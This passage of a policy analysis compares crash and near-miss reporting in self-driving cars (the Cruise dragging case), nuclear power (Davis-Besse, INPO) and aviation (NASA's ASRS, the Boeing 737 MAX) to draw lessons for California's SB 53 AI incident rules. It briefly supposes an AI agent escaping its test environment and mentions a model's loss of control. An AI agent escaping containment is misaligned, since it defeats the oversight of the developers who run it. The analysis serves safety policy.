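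NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave companies one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or required a tow truck. They had to report other crashes involving self-driving vehicles monthly. The order covers self-driving vehicles and cars with driver assistance that both steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. It applies only if the system was in use during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

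The reporting deadline runs from when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company therefore cannot delay its report by putting off its own investigation. NHTSA also publishes most of what it receives.

NHTSA has since relaxed its reporting deadlines. In May 2023 it gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, companies have five days for serious crashes too. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. They can also leave out some self-driving crashes that cause $1,000 of damage or less, such as when another car bumps into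 a robotaxi. NHTSA aimed to reduce the reporting burden and concentrate on information critical to safety. The five-day deadline is still shorter than the 15 days that SB 53 allows for most AI incidents.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

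The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, on a form where it was asked to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The report left out the dragging, and so did the follow-up report on 11 October. Cruise did not file a full account until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about the dragging all along, which would mean that the short deadline did not cause the omission.

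Cruise had given NHTSA the complete video on 3 October, the same day as the first false report. It gave less to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. An official said in a staff declaration filed with the CPUC (2023) that Cruise's representative neither mentioned the dragging nor offered any video on 3 October. The commission demanded the footage two days later and received it on 19 October.

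According to The Robot Report, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of the car's movement from another government agency. Cruise insists that it showed the DMV the complete video several times on 3 October. But the DMV also objected that Cruise had not disclosed the movement, and showing a regulator a video is a poor substitute for telling it what to look for.

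| Authority | Why it acted | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its cars posed an unreasonable risk | Immediate suspension of its permits for driverless testing and public service | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise had withheld information for 15 days | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Two crash reports were incomplete | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
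| US Attorney's Office | Cruise had filed a false record to influence an investigation | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years | November 2024 |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission asked why Cruise should not pay the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for all 15 days, and Cruise eventually agreed to pay that total of $112,500 (Claims Journal, 2024).

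NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at $1.5 million, but the sum was probably close to the maximum for the two reports. One went uncorrected for 31 days and the other for 23, for a total of 54 daily violations. At the 2025 maximum of $27,874 a day, 54 violations come to about $1.5 million. The settlement also covered any other faults in Cruise's past crash reports.

Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if Cruise meets its obligations for three years. They credited the company for publishing an internal investigation and no longer employing the people identified as responsible.

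### Gaps in the crash data

The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so crash counts are a poor measure of how safe a company is. Suppose one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 5 in 1 million. The first has four times as many crashes but is much safer, with 2 crashes per million miles compared with 5. NHTSA can require companies to report mileage, as it did in its settlement with Cruise, which had to report every 90 days how many miles its vehicles traveled in each zip code.

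Companies also report only the crashes they hear about. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data will learn of crashes that the maker of less connected cars would miss, so better monitoring can make a company's cars look more dangerous.

Some reports contain unverified allegations, and two companies may report the same crash. The 2025 changes also removed minor crashes from the data, so a lower total since then does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. A company can ask NHTSA to keep its written description of a crash confidential, and Cruise left the dragging out of that description. If NHTSA grants the request, outsiders have little chance of noticing an omission.

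The data are more useful for finding faults in one company's vehicles than for ranking companies, because a regulator can see that a mistake keeps happening without knowing the mileage. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the agency began investigating Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, some of which involved cars changing lanes into other vehicles. By August Avride was recalling 223 vehicles to correct their software.

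### Finding and punishing a missing report

A missing trial result is easy to detect because registration creates a public record with a due date. Researchers at Oxford can count the overdue trials without the FDA's help. A false result is much harder to detect because outsiders rarely have the patients' data.

Crashes don't follow a schedule, but they happen on public streets, in front of witnesses, and often involve the police or a hospital. Several authorities also questioned Cruise separately, so it could not rely on all of them missing the same fact. If an AI agent escapes its test environment inside a developer's own computers, there may be no outside witness.

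California could adapt clinical trial registration by listing the developers that SB 53 covers and the dates their confidential summaries are due. It could then publish which developers had filed on time without revealing what the summaries contained. This would expose missing reports, but the state would need raw evidence, such as test records, to detect false ones. Those records would serve the same purpose as the video in the Cruise case.

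The fines in the Cruise case totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension was a much heavier penalty because it immediately stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in the state. The DMV could impose it in three weeks, without going to court, because Cruise needed a permit to operate. AI developers need no such permit, and California has to go to court even to collect SB 53's modest penalties. An official with licensing power could shut down a service by mistake, but that power gives a company a strong reason to be candid.

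The size of a penalty matters little if nobody expects to pay it. FDA could raise its maximum fine tenfold without worrying sponsors, because they don't expect to be fined. California is better placed to enforce its rules because it has only a few large AI developers to watch, whereas FDA has thousands of sponsors. A small staff in California could check every filing.

Cruise's punishment is not evidence that regulators catch ordinary omissions. The crash was widely reported, and the woman Cruise's car dragged was badly hurt. Cruise later reviewed its other crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details about what its cars had done. Those four crashes happened at low speed and involved no severe injuries, and Cruise corrected the reports only after the dragging had brought its reporting under investigation.

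## Confidential reports of near misses in aviation and nuclear power

The authorities punished Cruise for leaving a fact out of its reports. American aviation regulators, by contrast, often waive the penalty for a pilot's mistake if the pilot reports it. Reactor operators share much of what they learn from their mistakes in confidence. Supporters of these arrangements argue that people report far more when nobody can use the report against them. Critics reply that secrecy also protects careless companies.

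### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Water escaped through the valve and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators thought the rising level meant the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious followed.

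Much the same thing happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. This time the reactor was near full power, the leak lasted more than two hours and part of the core melted. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

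The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning "fell between the cracks". An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about it.

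The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had also investigated the Davis-Besse event. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the NRC did not notify them before the accident.

The staff at Three Mile Island might have missed a warning even if one had arrived. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background sorted reports from other plants. The reports could take months to reach the right person, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them.

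A duty to report the Davis-Besse event to the regulator would have changed little, because the regulator already knew about it. No one in the industry was responsible for working out what the event meant for other plants and making sure their operators understood it.

### Event reports and INPO

American reactor operators must send the NRC a "licensee event report" after certain kinds of fault or mistake, and the NRC publishes most of these reports. The system existed before the Three Mile Island accident but worked poorly. The plant's operator repeatedly omitted information from its reports and analyzed failures badly. The NRC's safety advisers examined the licensee event reports from 1976 to 1978 in a review dated September 1979, six months after the accident (NRC, 1980). The NRC strengthened the system afterward.

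The utilities also created their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It evaluates every plant on site, accredits training, and analyzes events so that members can learn from them. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utility executives make up INPO's board, and an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, reviews its work. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

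INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. It also withholds some information from the regulator. In response to a records request, the NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gives it no access to the operating experience reports that members share through INPO's network.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors, points out that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. INPO's influence is partly financial. Camacho reports that insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. He adds that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected.

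### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Commercial reactors in the United States almost certainly became safer after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. By then they had run for a little over 400 reactor-years in total (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They have since run for more than 4,000 without another accident like it. If accidents had continued at one per 400 reactor-years, the country should have had about ten more, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even at one per 1,000 reactor-years the chance of none would be only about 2%.

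INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to establish, because every American nuclear operator belongs to it and researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. In the same period, the NRC changed its rules and operators improved their training and equipment. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and the NRC's focus on the largest risks.

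Some more direct evidence comes from 1998 modeling by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which, according to Camacho, linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Unexpected shutdowns matter for safety because the accident at Three Mile Island began with the kind of equipment fault that shuts a reactor down. But a model of shutdowns cannot show how many meltdowns INPO prevented, or whether INPO would have done worse if it had published its evaluations.

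The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. According to *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, an article in the newsletter *Energy Daily*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Some difference is expected, because INPO aims for excellence and the NRC enforces a legal minimum. Still, the comparison suggests that people who relied on the public record knew less about their local plant's weaknesses than its owners did.

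### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System began

A similar case to Davis-Besse occurred in aviation. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines, according to NASA (2016).

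The FAA opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said pilots would not report to the agency that could punish them, and proposed sending the reports to NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month.

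This is the best evidence that protection makes people report more, since the same workforce went from no reports to thousands a year. It does not show which protection mattered most. AOPA writes that the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity, so pilots gained a neutral recipient for their reports and a promise of leniency at about the same time.

### What happens to a report

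Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else involved in aviation can report an unsafe event or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what follows:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can recognize a serious hazard in an undramatic account.
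3. If the report describes a hazard that someone needs to fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organization that can act, such as the FAA or an airport.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. It sends back the part of the form that carries the name and date, which the reporter can keep as proof of filing.
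6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals. It also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The proof of filing matters because of the immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
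- the pilot reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, unless they concern accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

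The alerts often lead to small corrections. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles's airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The reports have also influenced general rules. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), they contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

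### What two million reports cannot show

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded many flights. A rise can simply mean that people are more willing to report. The immunity also affects what they choose to report, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from filing than one who has noticed a worn part. NASA does not verify the accounts, and fewer than 20% of them enter the public database.

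Nor can anyone count the crashes that the system prevented. In its anniversary newsletter, NASA calls that number "unknowable".

### Warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

Reports also don't help if the people who can fix a hazard ignore them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that there had been warnings for years. Between February 2020 and October 2024 pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, through a program that airlines run with the FAA. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers had proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act on the proposal.

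Automatic tracking data showed many more close encounters than pilots reported. The 85 reports amount to about 18 a year. One set of radar data showed about 67 encounters a year in which helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes using the airport. The FAA had these data but had not used them to count close encounters.

People also remained afraid despite promises of protection. Homendy said that some FAA staff would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One safety specialist described harassment for challenging unsafe practices, and several occasions when staff failed to make required reports.

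The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. In October 2026 the FAA instead extended confidentiality by exempting safety information that companies and others volunteer to a government-industry partnership from public records requests. The FAA feared that participants would otherwise withhold information, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

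The FAA could keep a pilot's account of a mistake confidential and still publish how often aircraft come too close, since it can count those encounters from radar data without anyone admitting a mistake. Publishing the counts might also have put pressure on the managers who rejected the controllers' proposal. In November 2026, a National Academies report found that hazardous gaps remained at the airport, according to *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026).

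### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

A regulator can also fail because it depends on a company for information. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the airplane's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on a single sensor that measured the airplane's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Two airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

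Most pilots could not have reported a problem with MCAS before the first crash because they did not know it existed. Good Morning America reported that the pilot manual did not mention it. Investigators for Democrats on the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had also concealed crucial information about the software from the FAA, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

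The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had authorized Boeing employees to do part of the certification work on its behalf. Those employees had to judge their employer's airplane while Boeing was under pressure to keep up with a new model from Airbus. The committee's final report, summarized in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), calls this arrangement "conflicted representation" and lists it among the five main causes of the airplane's failures.

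Better information would not have been enough. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change MCAS. The FAA let the airplane keep flying, and the second crash happened about three months later.

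The same could happen under AI laws that rely on confidential reports. California receives only developers' summaries of their own risk assessments, so it depends on developers more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Even the European Union's AI Office, which receives much more, needs staff who can find what a developer has left out and managers who will support them.

### What an AI reporting system could copy

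California's rules on critical safety incidents resemble parts of these systems but differ from them in important ways.

| System | Who reports | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee event reports | Reactor operators, by law | The NRC, which can punish them | Most of the reports |
| INPO evaluations | INPO's own inspectors | INPO and its members | No evaluations |
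| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Individual workers, voluntarily | NASA, which cannot punish them | Selected reports without names |
| SB 53 incident reports | Frontier developers, by law | The Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with other agencies | Anonymized yearly summaries |

Aviation and nuclear power both collect reports of events that hurt nobody. The United crew landed safely in 1974, and the Davis-Besse plant suffered no serious damage, but each event showed how a disaster could happen. SB 53 requires developers to report a model's loss of control only if it causes death or injury. This is one reason California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

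Immunity would have to work differently for AI. A pilot fears losing a license, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. An engineer who sets up a test badly and lets an agent escape has no license to lose, and SB 53's penalties fall on companies. The engineer is more likely to fear being fired, so keeping reports confidential from the employer and banning retaliation more broadly than SB 53 does would matter more than a promise of immunity from the state.

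A state could also offer developers limited immunity by waiving the penalty for a missed deadline if the developer reports the incident before anyone else finds it. As in aviation, the offer should exclude recklessness and deliberate falsehood. Otherwise a developer could knowingly run a dangerous test and avoid punishment by reporting it afterward.

Ideally, near-miss reports should go to a body that can't fine anyone, such as a research institute. The FAA's own program drew few reports in 1975, which suggests that the AI Office may have the same problem, since it both receives reports and seeks fines. But the FAA's program was voluntary, and reactor operators do submit required reports to the NRC even though it can punish them. A government could therefore require developers to report serious events to a regulator and have a separate body collect voluntary reports of less serious ones.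 That body would need technical staff and a guarantee that its warnings would be answered, because NASA can only recommend that someone fix a hazard.

### The case against secrecy

Confidentiality protects workers in aviation and companies in nuclear power. NASA withholds the name of a worker who made a mistake but publishes many of the accounts. INPO doesn't disclose a company's performance to the people who live near its reactors. The campaign group Nukewatch objects that INPO deals with safety problems without creating the public record that the law requires of the NRC.

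The objection became stronger in 2026. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended a plan to reduce NRC inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is robust. The public cannot check that argument against INPO's evaluations. If legislators create a confidential system for AI, they should therefore add it to the public duties in SB 53, not replace those duties with it.

### Whether competing AI developers would share

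INPO depends on the belief that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry, but not every nuclear company acts on that belief. Of nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho, though some of the others were still considering it. A company that has not yet built a reactor gains little from operating advice, and its investors may see membership as an expense.

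AI developers have even more reason to withhold details of incidents. Many of the utilities that founded INPO had local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a frank account of an incident could show a rival how a company trains or tests its models. Removing names from reports would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. An account from one of thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace, but if only five companies run large numbers of agents, a few details may be enough to identify the source.

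NASA's model suits AI better than INPO's in this respect, because it relies on reports from individuals rather than employers. An AI researcher could report a near miss even if the company wanted to keep it quiet, provided the law overrode any confidentiality agreement that prohibited the report. The body receiving the reports could follow the example of NASA's analysts, publishing the general lesson and leaving out details that would expose a trade secret or the person who made the report.

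Legislators could also give developers a financial reason to cooperate, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. Suppose five developers each had to carry $500 million of insurance and split any further damage equally. If one caused a $3 billion accident, its insurance would pay the first $500 million and all five would owe $500 million each for the rest. Each would then want to know how its competitors tested their models, and would have grounds to insist on inspections. Careful developers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones, though, so they would probably oppose the scheme unless they could expel members that failed inspections or charge them more.
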